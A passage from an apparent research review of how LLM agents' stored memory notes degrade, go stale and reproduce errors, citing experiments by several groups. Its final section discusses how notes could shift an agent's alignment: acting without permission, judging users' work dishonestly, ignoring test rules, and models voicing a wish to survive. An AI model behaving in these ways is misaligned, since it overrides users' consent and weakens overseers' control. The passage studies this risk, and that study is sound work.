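The original test also has a selection problem. Zhang and colleagues picked the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on the next attempt. A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved in at least five of ten attempts without memory, gives a fairer estimate. On these, accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point loss is serious, but much smaller than the original test's fall from 100% to 53%. After ten rounds, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten attempts.

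### Agents that manage their own memory

The decline might come from the rigid update procedure, which makes the model revise its notes whether or not it has learned anything. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave four models a general coding agent, OpenCode, and let them inspect, revise and delete their notes freely. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
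|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and peaked between steps 32 and 128. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each fallen 10 points below their no-memory scores, and GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting score. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its no-memory score, which contradicts the paper's statement that every model fell to its no-memory level or below.

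Each puzzle is worth two points here, so a difference of 10 points means five puzzles. The drop from the highest score also overstates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. The paper's survey of seven published memory systems has the same weakness. All seven declined from their peak in at least one setting, but some decline was almost certain because a final score can never be higher than the peak. The size of the losses is more informative. On AppWorld, ACE lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop, none of the seven systems lost more than 7.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

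Input length explains little of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues added puzzles to lengthen the input from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 lost 3.6 points and GPT-5.5 lost 2.2. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. With badly degraded notes, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% when it was given a prompt found by automatic search. That prompt instructed the model to treat the notes as a tentative hint and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning. It worked by making the model rely less on the notes. Similarly, instructing a model to use its own knowledge stops it from following a false document.

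### Which part of the update does the damage?

Updating notes can lose information in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do during each update. GPT-5.4 received 400 solved puzzles one at a time and had to write notes after each. It then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

| What each update allowed | New puzzles solved (%) |
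|---|---|
| Rewriting old notes in place | 43.2 |
| Adding notes only, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting notes, but not editing them | 64.0 |
| Adding notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeping raw records and writing no notes | 76.6 |

Banning rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes raised it by another 20. These figures suggest that letting the model see its old notes does more damage than letting it rewrite them, though the paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step. If the model can see an old note while it writes a new one, a mistake in the old note can affect how it interprets the next record. Errors then spread even though the old text never changes. The 6.8-point gain could also be chance, since the score of 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8, and the restricted versions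 have no error estimate.

Hiding the old notes helped only when updates were frequent. With eight puzzles per update, the model scored 56% with the old notes hidden and 58% with them visible after 200 puzzles. With the notes hidden, the model also had no way to check which lessons it had already written, so the store grew to nearly five times as many entries as with them visible and eventually overflowed the context window.

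The model scored 14 points higher when it could delete notes as well as add them, compared with only adding. A smaller store can therefore work better, provided that the model deletes whole notes and doesn't reword the rest.

The model scored 70.0% with notes written once from fresh records and 76.6% with the raw records in the table, which contained solutions as program code. With records that described the solutions in words, it scored 70.4%, so the notes were about as useful as those records. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' view that the remaining gap comes from information lost when the model first turns a record into a note. The serious losses came later, as notes influenced or replaced one another.

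Larger batches avoided most of the decline. With 32 puzzles per update, accuracy was 56.2% after 100 puzzles and 59.0% after 400. A model that sees many examples at once can better judge which ones belong together, and it makes far fewer updates.

### How useful notes go wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: misgrouping, lost conditions and overfitting. In misgrouping, the model merges lessons from tasks that only look alike. One set of puzzles required the solver to keep the objects inside a frame and erase everything else. GPT-5.4's note on these puzzles also included steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and marking the centre of its partner inside. Those steps came from two other types of puzzle, and no puzzle in the set combined them.

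The model could tell the six types apart when it had enough time. When it could keep raw records instead of writing notes immediately, its store eventually contained clean examples of every type, but only after 568 puzzles. A model that has to write a general lesson after every few tasks must do so before it has sorted its evidence.

A misgrouped or overly broad note can make a model fail an easy task it would otherwise solve. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, the store in one run held a single note, an instruction to find the frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. GPT-5.4 then received a new puzzle that only required erasing all objects of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a program that solved all ten test grids. With the note, it wrote one that treated the coloured object as a frame, returned an empty grid in the example shown and solved none of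 the ten.

When a note leaves out the conditions under which a lesson holds, the lesson seems to apply everywhere. A ScienceWorld note recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for tasks that change a substance's state, although some of those tasks require freezing. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent scored 203 points lower in total with notes that combined lessons from all tasks so far than with notes written for the current task alone. A model judged about five times as many entries to be overgeneralised in the combined notes as in the single-task notes, and about twenty times as many to be useless.

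One WebShop note was an instruction to turn to the next page of results if the first page held no plausible match, and to continue until a suitable item appeared, with no other condition for stopping. With this note, GPT-5.4-mini made 421 page turns in 50 shopping tasks and bought the right product in 7 of them. After the researchers deleted the note, one of eight, page turns fell to 181 and successes rose to 14. For GPT-5-mini, successes rose from 18 to 23. Each figure comes from a single run, but page turns fell by more than half for both models. All 128 records behind the notes were perfect purchases, so a harmful note can come from successful experiences.

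Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which a note fits past examples too closely. When the model was repeatedly given puzzles of one type, its notes kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An ALFWorld note about cooling a mug assumed an already open cabinet, so it helped little with other objects or destinations.

Systems that learn from failed attempts, such as ReasoningBank, face an additional risk. In one run of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 received its failed attempts along with its successful ones. A recurring bug in the failed programs erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated the erasure as a deliberate operation and wrote a detailed strategy for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, which none of the puzzles required. Two of the five notes left at the end described this invented rule.

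Damage can also happen in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) calls this context collapse and describes a case from AppWorld in which a model had to rewrite all its notes at every update. As the notes grew long, the model compressed them into a much shorter, less informative summary, and performance dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues recorded a similar event on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes totaling about 48,500 characters into one note of under 2,000 at round 169. Qwen3.5 27B then fell from 37 completed chores to 24, and the smallest model from 35 to 29, though both still did better than without memory. ACE avoids full rewrites by adding and changing individual entries, but its 50-point loss on AppWorld shows that notes can also get worse gradually.

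### Do the notes drift toward the model's prior?

Zhang argues, in a web article that shares the paper's title (*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*), that repeated rewriting pulls notes toward the model's prior for what a good lesson looks like. Each rewrite is most likely to drop specific facts, because they are the hardest details to predict from the rest of the text. The theory of iterated learning predicts the same pull toward the prior for a store that the system overwrites.

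In one example, GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times while looking at the same puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. By the fiftieth, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which sounds more general but omits the hint to look at size. The model lost this detail even though it had the puzzle in front of it as fresh evidence in every round.

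If notes only became vaguer, an agent would gradually return to its no-memory behaviour and stop there. The two smaller Qwen models on ALFWorld fit this pattern, ending almost exactly at their no-memory scores. The puzzle with the frame doesn't fit, because a specific but wrong note moved GPT-5.4 away from an answer it reached easily on its own. Notes can therefore drift toward the prior in style while pushing behaviour further from what the trained model would do without them. Unlike the paraphrasing experiments, these tests didn't measure whether the text became more probable to the model, so Zhang's explanation rests on examples and its fit with the scores.

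### Keeping the raw records

If summaries lose what matters, an agent could keep its records instead. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping records with writing notes on ALFWorld in four repeated runs. GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of chores without memory and 91% with all the records in its input. With notes, it completed 75% using ACE, 69% using *Agent Workflow Memory* and 57% using Dynamic Cheatsheet. GPT-5-mini completed 51% without memory and 82% with the records. Of the three note systems, only ACE improved its score, to 60%.

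Records had a smaller advantage over notes on AppWorld, where notes scored higher in two cases. Qwen3.5 27B scored 76% with ACE notes written with access to correct answers, compared with 73% for the best set of records. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ordinary ACE notes and at most 70% with records. A model had first summarised each record separately, so the records in these comparisons weren't entirely raw. The summaries may have done so little harm because each covered only one task.

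In the puzzle stream, Zhang and colleagues let the model choose at each step whether to keep a raw record, delete an entry or write a note. The model quickly filled the space for records, whether the limit was 50 or 100, and wrote few notes. When they tested it at four points in the stream, the model kept nearly all of the gain from memory with only the records, but never beat its no-memory score with only the notes.

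According to the paper's abstract, letting the model choose when to write notes doubled accuracy compared with compulsory note-writing. The ten-run repeats are hard to reconcile with that claim. After 400 puzzles, the model that could choose scored higher than the model that had to write notes when updates covered one puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when they covered batches of 8 (39.8% against 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). The evidence for keeping records is therefore stronger than the evidence that models can choose well when to write notes.

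Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent can't accumulate raw records forever, because the history would become too long to read and lessons from separate records are hard to combine without some abstraction. In one of their tests, 1,200 puzzles with solutions took up about 733,000 tokens, so roughly 1,600 would fill a context window of a million tokens. An agent that works every day would eventually have to search its records and read only a few. The comparisons above don't show how well that works, because they put all the records in the input.

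### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

Accurate records can also become false when the world changes, and better summaries can't fix this. The stored text stays the same, but the agent's answers drift away from the facts.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which outdated entries make a memory store worse than none. Suppose the system retrieves an outdated entry in half of its tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time. The agent then gives the outdated answer in 40% of tasks. If the entries that are still correct raise its success rate by less than 40 points, it would do better with no memory. Current models usually follow a plausible document, so the agent is likely to follow most of the outdated entries it retrieves, and the outcome depends mostly on how often the search returns them.

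Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent that had to pick the right tool for each task. Partway through, the correct tool changed without notice. In the phase after the change, an agent that kept every memory entry active succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent without memory. An agent that replaced an old entry only after a new success also scored 21%, because it kept choosing the old tool and so never had a success to record. Their own system, TEPA, scored 95%. It counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts each entry and moves contradicted entries to an archive that ordinary searches skip.

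The rule for removing entries strongly affects how long a contradicted entry stays in the notes. TEPA estimates an entry's reliability as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), where s is the number of times evidence supported it and f the number of times evidence contradicted it. It archives the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3. An entry that evidence has supported ten times would be archived only after 25 contradictions. A second rule, which uses only recent outcomes, reacts much sooner.

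The agent in this simulation was a fixed program, not a language model, so the 21% and 31% illustrate the logic of the store and do not measure how often a real model would be misled. Zhou and colleagues used a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only in a separate test of questions about changing facts. It scored 58% when the store kept all entries active, and 89% both with TEPA and with a simple store that replaced each old value with the newest one. When the history was very long, the model answered none of the questions correctly with TEPA and 35% with the store that kept everything.

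People rarely announce that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 conversations in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 55.2% of questions correctly with the full conversation in its input. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it answered 92% of direct questions about the change correctly. When a question assumed that the old fact still held, it detected the problem only 30% of the time.

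Memory systems built on the older GPT-4o-mini did much worse, and Chao and colleagues examined the best of them, LightMem, to find out why. When a new remark contradicted an old entry, the system found that entry in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store. For questions that assumed the old fact, the system retrieved the new entry 77.5% of the time, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. The old entry usually ranked first in the search results, probably because it was more similar to the question.

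Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks old entries, including those on related subjects, whenever new evidence arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it gave suitable answers to only 32% to 43% of ordinary requests, such as planning a commute, so marking an entry as outdated doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the change.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* calls it state drift when a model has the current fact in its input but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions for which the input contained all the necessary evidence. Judges from two model families attributed 16 of these failures to state drift, or about 5% of all the questions. This share is probably an upper bound, since human annotators used the label less often.

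State drift was far more common in conversations designed to provoke it. In some of these, a number changed and the model had to recalculate another that depended on it. With the whole conversation in its input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 14.9% of the time and the outdated answer the test targeted 64.0%. Mem0, a popular memory system, raised the share of current answers only to 17.7%. StateMem, a new system that records how facts depend on one another, reached 36.3%, although its design closely matches the traps in the test.

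A store therefore needs revision, even though repeated rewriting damages it. One way to revise it without rewording entries is to retire whole entries. In the StateMem experiments, a basic version that only extracted facts from the conversation scored 17.4%. It scored 29.8% when it also marked replaced facts as inactive but kept them in the store for later checks.

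## How does a single mistake persist and reproduce in memory?

Retiring a wrong note stops the agent from reading it again, but it may not remove the mistake. By then the agent may have acted on the note, and the logs of those actions are also in the store. A later consolidation step can infer the same wrong rule from those logs.

### One mistake, followed through the loop

The coding agent fixed three date tests by changing the time-zone setting, then stored the note "date failures come from the time-zone setting". Suppose the next date test fails because of a leap-year bug instead.

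1. The system retrieves the note because both tasks concern dates.
2. The agent changes the time-zone setting, which doesn't help. It then finds the leap-year bug and fixes it, and the test passes.
3. The system logs the whole attempt as a success, including the useless change.
4. After a few more tasks like this one, the model reads the logs to draw lessons. Successful repairs of date tests nearly all begin with a change to the time zone, so it writes a new note: "when a date test fails, check the time zone first".

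If an operator now deletes the first note, the second remains, and even if both are deleted, the model can infer the rule a third time from the logs. The logs accurately record what the agent did and what happened, but the model can easily miss that the agent changed the setting only because a note recommended it.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish error reproduction from error propagation, in which the agent keeps retrieving and following the original mistake. Reproduction takes more steps: an old rule affects an action, a log records the action, and the model infers a new rule from the log.

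A mistake probably survives this chain most easily when it is mild enough for the task to succeed anyway. If following the rule made the task fail, the model might draw the opposite lesson from the log. But failure doesn't guarantee that the model will correct the mistake. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mistook a recurring bug in failed programs for part of the solution.

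Removing a mistake completely requires a record of which notes were in the agent's input when it produced each log. Wang and colleagues describe a scheme in which each log keeps the identifiers of those notes even after the notes are gone. An operator could then trace and delete every later rule that the model inferred from the affected logs, and exclude those logs from future consolidation. This would also prevent true observations in the logs, such as the fact that the leap-year fix worked, from informing new notes.

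### An update that erases the evidence

A mistake can also last without reproducing if it replaces the only correct entry. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the memory system Mem0. A user called Dave mentioned that he had gone to a car show "last weekend", and Mem0 stored this. When he later talked about a different car show, Mem0 treated the second visit as a correction of the first and changed the entry to "last Friday". After that, no search of the store could recover the first date.

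Other updates removed details. One update changed an entry about a new tennis racket and the shop it came from into one about improving at tennis with a new racket, so the system could no longer answer where the user had bought the racket. These cases come from an error analysis that GPT-5.4 wrote from the results of automatic tracing, and Deng and colleagues warn that the analysis may contain minor inaccuracies.

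Researchers traced wrong answers in four memory systems by adding code to record what each step read and wrote. For each wrong answer, they looked for the earliest faulty step whose correction would have produced the right answer, assuming that all later steps worked. Annotators did this by hand for 160 failures, 40 from each system. Some facts were never stored. In other cases, an update damaged the entry, the search missed it, or the model had the right entry in its input and still answered wrongly.

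Finding the faulty step is difficult even with a complete record. Each system's logs ran to more than a million tokens, and in the first round of labelling, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of cases. The best automatic method, using GPT-5.4, identified the right step in 46% of failures, even though it had the correct answer to the question, which an operator may not have. Deleting a bad entry may therefore be much easier than finding it.

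Although the tracing was imperfect, it helped Deng and colleagues decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and the system's score on new conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7% after three rounds. When the same model rewrote the prompts without knowing which step had failed, the score fell to 44.7%.

### Do agents repeat the mistakes in their records?

In Dave's case, the wrong entry misled a model that answered questions. A mistake spreads to new records only if an agent copies it into its own work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) with three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The first wrote programs to answer questions about hospital records, the second planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent stored past tasks with its own outputs, without distilling them into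 notes, and read one to four of these records before a new task.

All three showed what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following, meaning that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. The measure of similarity depended on the agent. For the hospital agent, they compared tasks by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and compared programs with a tool that detects plagiarised code. For the driving agent, they calculated the similarity of two paths as

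exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the lists of coordinates that describe the paths. The result is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart. For the network agent, they compared traffic features one by one and used embeddings for the outputs.

As the stores grew, average task similarity and average output similarity rose together. This alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its store could also produce outputs like the stored ones. For the driving agent, the paper's description is inconsistent. The main text describes comparing the new path with the retrieved one, but the appendix describes comparing it with the correct one, which would measure accuracy instead.

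A second experiment gives much better evidence. The driving agent retrieved the same records as before, but each record now contained the path a human driver had taken instead of the agent's own output. The agent did better with the human paths from the start, which shows that the stored paths influenced its driving. When the system stored every output, or filtered them only loosely, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent completed more tasks. This would be expected if the agent copies errors from old records into new ones and then copies them again.

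With strict filtering, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the human paths. Ida's Japanese slides on the work, *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (2026), suggest that the human path isn't always the best one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test counts a path as successful when it stays close to the human one. A path the model has already produced successfully may also be an easier example for it to follow.

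Xiong and colleagues also added random errors to the driving agent's initial records. Its performance dropped sharply within the first 500 tasks, even when the system stored nothing new. Errors can't reproduce in a store that never changes, so this drop must come from the agent copying the bad records directly.

### Filtering what enters the store

If agents copy their records, the quality of those records matters more than their number. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to the store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

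| What the system adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial records only) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

For the hospital and driving agents, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, even though it left them with more than ten times as many records. The strictest rule was best for all three agents. It stands in for a human reviewer and uses the correct answer, which the agent doesn't have. A model's approval was a poor substitute except for the hospital agent. No condition in the study used an empty store, so these figures show drift from a small store of selected examples, not from a no-memory baseline.

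Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in July 2026, and Ida summarises its new results. In one experiment, an artificial agent predicts the values of a hidden mathematical function, so the researchers can calculate the exact error in each record. The agent succeeded in 67.5% of tasks with its initial records and in 55.5% when the system stored every output. When the system stored only predictions with an error of at most 1.6, the rate was 63.2%. It rose to 65.8% with a limit of 1.4, 67.4% with 1.2 and 71.0% with 1.0. Only the tightest limit did better than adding nothing, so a filter that removes only the worst mistakes can still leave an agent less successful than it was before it stored its own work.

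The driving agent followed the same pattern, scoring 36.9%, 40.0% and 47.4% with three model judges of increasing quality, against 40.1% with its initial records. The researchers had trained the best judge on 300 examples of right and wrong outputs. Results for the network agent changed a lot between the two versions of the paper, from 63.3% to 85.4% with the strictest rule, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

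### Deleting records that lead to bad results

Some bad records will pass any filter, so Xiong and colleagues tested a rule for deleting records based on the results of the tasks that used them. Once the system has retrieved a record about five times, it averages the results of those tasks and deletes the record if the average is too low. Each new task therefore also tests the records the agent read. In the revised paper, they describe these later results as free quality labels.

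When results were checked against known answers, deletion raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and cut its store from 1,012 records to 784. The network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7%, and the driving agent's by less than one point. When a model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%. An unreliable judge can apparently do more damage by deleting good records than it prevents by deleting bad ones.

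A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. It reduced the hospital agent's store to 302 records without lowering accuracy. With both rules, the agent kept only 248 records and scored 42.9%.

Many of the deleted records were not obviously wrong. They closely resembled new tasks but led to outputs unlike the stored ones, which suggests that the agent couldn't use them. The revised paper's abstract describes some records that look correct as misleading. In such cases, the mistake lies in matching the record to the task, so checking the record when it is stored would miss it.

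Unlike deleting a rule and keeping the logs, deleting records based on their results removes the raw records that the agent was copying. But it doesn't trace the copies, so if the agent copied a bad record into ten new ones before the system deleted the original, each of the ten stays until it has led to enough bad results of its own.

### Do wrong notes lead to new wrong notes?

With raw records, copying is enough to pass on a mistake. With distilled notes, the model also has to infer the wrong rule again. Wang and colleagues express the chance of this at a single consolidation step as the product of three probabilities:

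q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model reads at least one log that the agent produced with a bad note in its input. Given such a log, α is the chance that the new note is bad, and η is the chance that the system then stores it. Suppose q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.8. Their product, 0.16, is the chance that a step adds a bad note descended from an earlier one. A filter that lowered η to 0.2 would reduce this chance to 0.04. Excluding all logs produced with a bad note in the input would make q zero, and so the chance would also be zero.

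Wang and colleagues' result covers only one step, so the product is not a growth rate and doesn't show whether mistakes build up over many steps. Predicting that would require knowing how many new bad notes each old one leads to before the system removes it, which they didn't measure.

They did look for signs of inheritance in their own experiments. In six combinations of model and test environment, they traced each stored note back to its parents, the older notes in the agent's input when it produced the logs behind the new note. They flagged a note as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the note than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six combinations, notes with at least one flagged parent were flagged more often than notes with none. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, with Llama 4 Scout on the simulated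 chores of ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues present this audit as descriptive, not as evidence of cause. Some notes may come up mainly on difficult tasks, where success is lower whatever the notes contain. The researchers didn't report how many notes were in each group, and they hadn't rechecked the totals against the detailed logs.

The labels are also noisy, because three retrievals were enough to judge a note. With stored notes, Llama completed about 43% of the ALFWorld chores. A harmless note retrieved for three chores would then be flagged, for having at most one success, about 61% of the time. A parent and its descendant often concern the same kind of task. If the system retrieves both for the same chores and most of those chores fail, both are flagged even if neither contains an error. The gap of 0.55 is therefore consistent with error reproduction, but shared noise and shared difficulty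 could also produce a gap. A decisive test would plant a known wrong rule, let the agent act on it, delete the rule and check whether the model infers it again.

### Discarding notes after each task

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues propose that agents stop storing distilled notes. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps raw records of tasks and outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves up to five similar records and either gives them to the agent directly or has the model turn them into temporary guidance. This guidance can be action patterns or a broader plan drawn from successful attempts, or warnings drawn from failures. After the task, the system deletes the guidance and stores the new record.

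The paper illustrates this with an invented chore, in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. Earlier attempts with other food failed because the agent tried to heat something it wasn't holding, or put it on the table before heating it. The model uses these failures to write a short list of warnings for the egg. If the next chore is to clean a mug, the system writes a new list from the records, so a warning that only makes sense for heating can't carry over as a stored rule.

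The system chooses between direct use and the three kinds of guidance by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. It normally picks the option with the highest value of

r + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

where r is the option's average result on those tasks, N is the number of tasks and n is how many of them used the option. The square root favours options that the system has rarely tried. Each result counts as 1 or 0, minus 0.05 if the model had to write guidance. Depending on the model and environment, the system chose to use the records directly in 18% to 31% of tasks.

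Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models in ALFWorld, WebShop's online shop and ScienceWorld's science tasks. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. They then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows final success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent could read | Average success (%) |
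|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6 |
| Distilled notes | 49.0 |
| Distilled notes and raw records | 49.3 |
| Raw records | 53.5 |
| Temporary guidance or raw records | 59.9 |

Agents with only notes did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations, but agents with both notes and raw records did worse on average than agents with only the records. This agrees with the earlier evidence that rewritten notes help an agent less than the records they came from. Agents with the new design did better than agents with only raw records in all nine combinations, and made slightly fewer model calls per task (about 9.3 against 9.5).

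In a more direct comparison, the models wrote guidance by the same procedure but stored it for later tasks instead of deleting it. Llama scored 28.0 points higher on ALFWorld and 12.3 points higher on WebShop when it deleted its guidance, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 3.3 and 6.7 points higher. When Llama kept its guidance, it completed 26.7% of the ALFWorld chores, less than the 29.3% it completed without any memory.

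These gains don't establish that mistakes had reproduced, because an agent can also do badly when it retrieves an old note that suits a different task. A further test on WebShop suggests that such direct reuse can hurt performance by itself. GPT-5.5 checked the notes that the agent had written, and Wang and colleagues added the approved ones to the new design as a fixed collection. Success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, even though a fixed collection can't accumulate new errors. For an agent that relied on notes alone, the same kind of check raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. Neither result comes with an estimate of random variation.

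They also compared the design with AutoRefine, which scores notes by how often they accompany success. AutoRefine regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the notes it has used enough to judge. It averaged 46.7% across all nine combinations, below the 49.0% for notes without such pruning. AutoRefine also writes and retrieves notes differently, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning is useless.

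The design's advantage over raw records depends on its settings in at least one case. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the design scored 54.0%, against 50.7% for raw records. Wang and colleagues then tried eight other settings, varying the number of records retrieved, the number of past tasks consulted and the weight given to older results. All eight scored below raw records, between 44.7% and 50.0%. On ALFWorld, the same eight changes also lowered the design's score, but it still beat raw records.

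### What feedback remains through the records

Discarding guidance makes η zero because no distilled note enters the store, but the model can still write bad guidance. If an agent follows mistaken temporary guidance and searches every cupboard before it uses the microwave, the stored record will include that search, perhaps followed by success. On a similar chore, the system may retrieve this record and the model may infer the same advice. A mistake can also persist through the log of which kind of guidance worked, because a lucky success makes the system more likely to choose that kind again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both paths.

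Experiments by Xiong and colleagues show that feedback through raw records can be strong. Their agents wrote no rules, yet the driving agent fell further and further behind its error-free version when the system stored everything. An agent that discards its guidance but keeps every record can still decline in the same way.

The new design has some protection against mistakes. Two of its three kinds of guidance use only successful records, and the third uses failures mainly as warnings. A wrong rule also has to be derived from the records again each time instead of persisting by default, and it competes with whatever the newer records show. The protection is weaker when a useless or harmful step happens to accompany success, as in the time zone example, because a filter on outcomes can't detect a mistake in a task that succeeded.

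### When does an agent follow a wrong note?

A wrong rule can reproduce through the logs only if the agent acts on it, and agents don't always do so. In *LLM Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), corrupting an agent's distilled notes changed its behaviour little. This seems to conflict with the work on experience-following, but those agents read raw records of earlier outputs. A raw record shows the agent exactly what it did last time, while a distilled note usually has to be interpreted before it leads to any action, and the agent can read it without changing what it does.

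Wang and colleagues compared the effects of correct and incorrect notes, called skills. GPT-5.5 first wrote pairs of skills for the simulated apps of AppWorld, with each pair giving a correct and an incorrect rule for the same situation. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks. It completed 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones.

The agent solved about five more tasks with the correct skills than with none, and about one fewer with the wrong skills. The six-task difference between the two sets shows that the content of distilled notes can matter a good deal. The small loss is weak evidence of how often the agent followed the wrong skills, because it had failed 23 of the 30 tasks without any skills. Wrong advice on those tasks couldn't lower its score, so it could lose seven tasks at most. A difference of one task could also be chance.

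An agent may also follow a wrong note, waste several steps and still finish the task, so a test of whether it uses its notes has to compare its actions as well as its scores.

Zhang and colleagues examined harmful notes about turning pages on WebShop and finding frames in puzzles, and both notes changed what the agent did. Each named a specific action that seemed appropriate to the situation. Corrupting a note that only advises the agent to plan carefully would probably change much less, since the original didn't determine any particular action.

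The model's existing knowledge should also matter, as it did in some of the tests with false sentences about obscure and popular subjects. The driving agent had only one record to read and little basis for preferring any other exact coordinates, so it had good reason to copy the record. An agent that can already do the task can do it without following a bad note, and is more likely to do so if its instructions present notes as tentative. The most dangerous wrong notes are therefore specific, easy to apply and about matters on which the model has no firm expectations, such as a note that overstates what a user has permitted.

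If the model sees its old notes while it writes new ones, as in some of the puzzle experiments, a mistake can pass from one note to the next even if no agent ever acts on it. A store could accumulate errors this way while the agent behaves much as it would without memory. The errors would show only when one of them gave a usable instruction for a new task.

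## Can a model's own notes change its conduct and judgement?

Notes can change how readily an agent acts without permission, how honestly it judges a user's work and whether it follows the rules of a test. Researchers call the match between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions "alignment". If a model's weights stay fixed after release, any later change in its conduct has to come from what it reads.

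### The argument that memory can change alignment

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, predicted that companies would give agents memory because a worker who can't learn on the job is of limited use. An agent that has solved a hard problem should store its conclusion so that it doesn't have to solve the problem again. Most conclusions only help the agent pursue the goals it already has, but some change what those goals require. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killed animals. Similarly, an agent trained to be honest and harmless toward people would act differently on the same values if it concluded that some animals or AI systems are people and stored that belief.

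Herd doubted that developers could easily block such beliefs, because they are hard to separate from the beliefs that make an agent useful. In April 2025 the evidence consisted of anecdotes, such as reports of chat sessions in which a model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, and called for experiments.

Most commenters on the essay agreed with it, but two gave reasons for doubt. Noosphere89 described what a model with fixed weights can learn from its input as "way too weak to matter". If that were true, notes could hardly change an agent's conduct. Another, gwern, concluded that ChatGPT's memory was ordinary retrieval plus a written summary of the user, and that it had made no big difference. A third, plex, went further than Herd and expected most current alignment work to fail on future systems. Herd replied that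 such agents would still be built around a trained model, so aligning that model would still matter. If Herd is right, the same kind of note should affect some models much less than others.

Later experiments count against the objection that learning from text is too weak. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs shift as they converse and read, and that their tool choices shift to match.

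### From a harmless chore to a dangerous task

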